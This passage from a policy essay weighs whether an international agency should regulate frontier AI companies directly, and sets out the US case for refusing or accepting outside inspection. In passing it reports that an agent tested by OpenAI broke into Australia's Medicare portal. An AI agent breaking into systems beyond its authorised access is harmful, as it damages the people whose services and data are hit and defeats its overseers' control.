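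Direct regulation should, however, appeal to a government that distrusts its rival's regulators. It would put the same duties on OpenAI and DeepSeek, and the United States would not have to rely on Chinese officials' reports about DeepSeek. But either government could still obstruct the inspectors, so the agency might not get equal access to both companies.

Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, is sceptical of global AI governance but thinks it very important to work with the leading companies to get some minimum guarantees. He told RIA Novosti (2026) that the IAEA already works this way with Rosatom. But Rosatom belongs to the Russian state, so this is hardly an example of bypassing a government. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in November that companies that build AI must be held accountable,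 as the makers of aircraft and medicines are. National regulators do most of the work of holding those makers accountable, so his examples support placing duties on states at least as well as placing them on companies.

Direct regulation would probably provoke more resistance from the United States and China than regulating only states, especially if the agency could impose penalties. Countries without a frontier developer might prefer it, since it would give them some influence over companies they cannot control alone.

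### The case for refusing and the case for accepting

An elected government can argue that it answers to voters for how it regulates its companies, while an international inspector does not. An agency would also collect secrets from every leading lab, and one spy on its staff could pass them to a less careful government. If another state cheated as the Soviet Union did, American developers would slow down while a hidden project continued. The United States can already stop an American model without an agency, as its order to Anthropic in June showed.

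The first argument for the United States to accept outside oversight is that its AI companies affect people who cannot vote there. Australians had no say over how OpenAI tested the agent that broke into their Medicare portal. Refusing oversight also leaves Americans exposed to accidents in Chinese labs, which they have no right to inspect. While its companies still lead, the United States could bargain for a defence exemption and a right to reject inspectors, and it might get worse terms later.

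The arguments for refusing outside oversight are convincing against an agency that would store copies of model weights or could stop an American training run without American consent. They are much weaker against shared tests, incident reports, and inspections that begin in both countries on the same day, because these measures reveal less and each government can withdraw if the other cheats.
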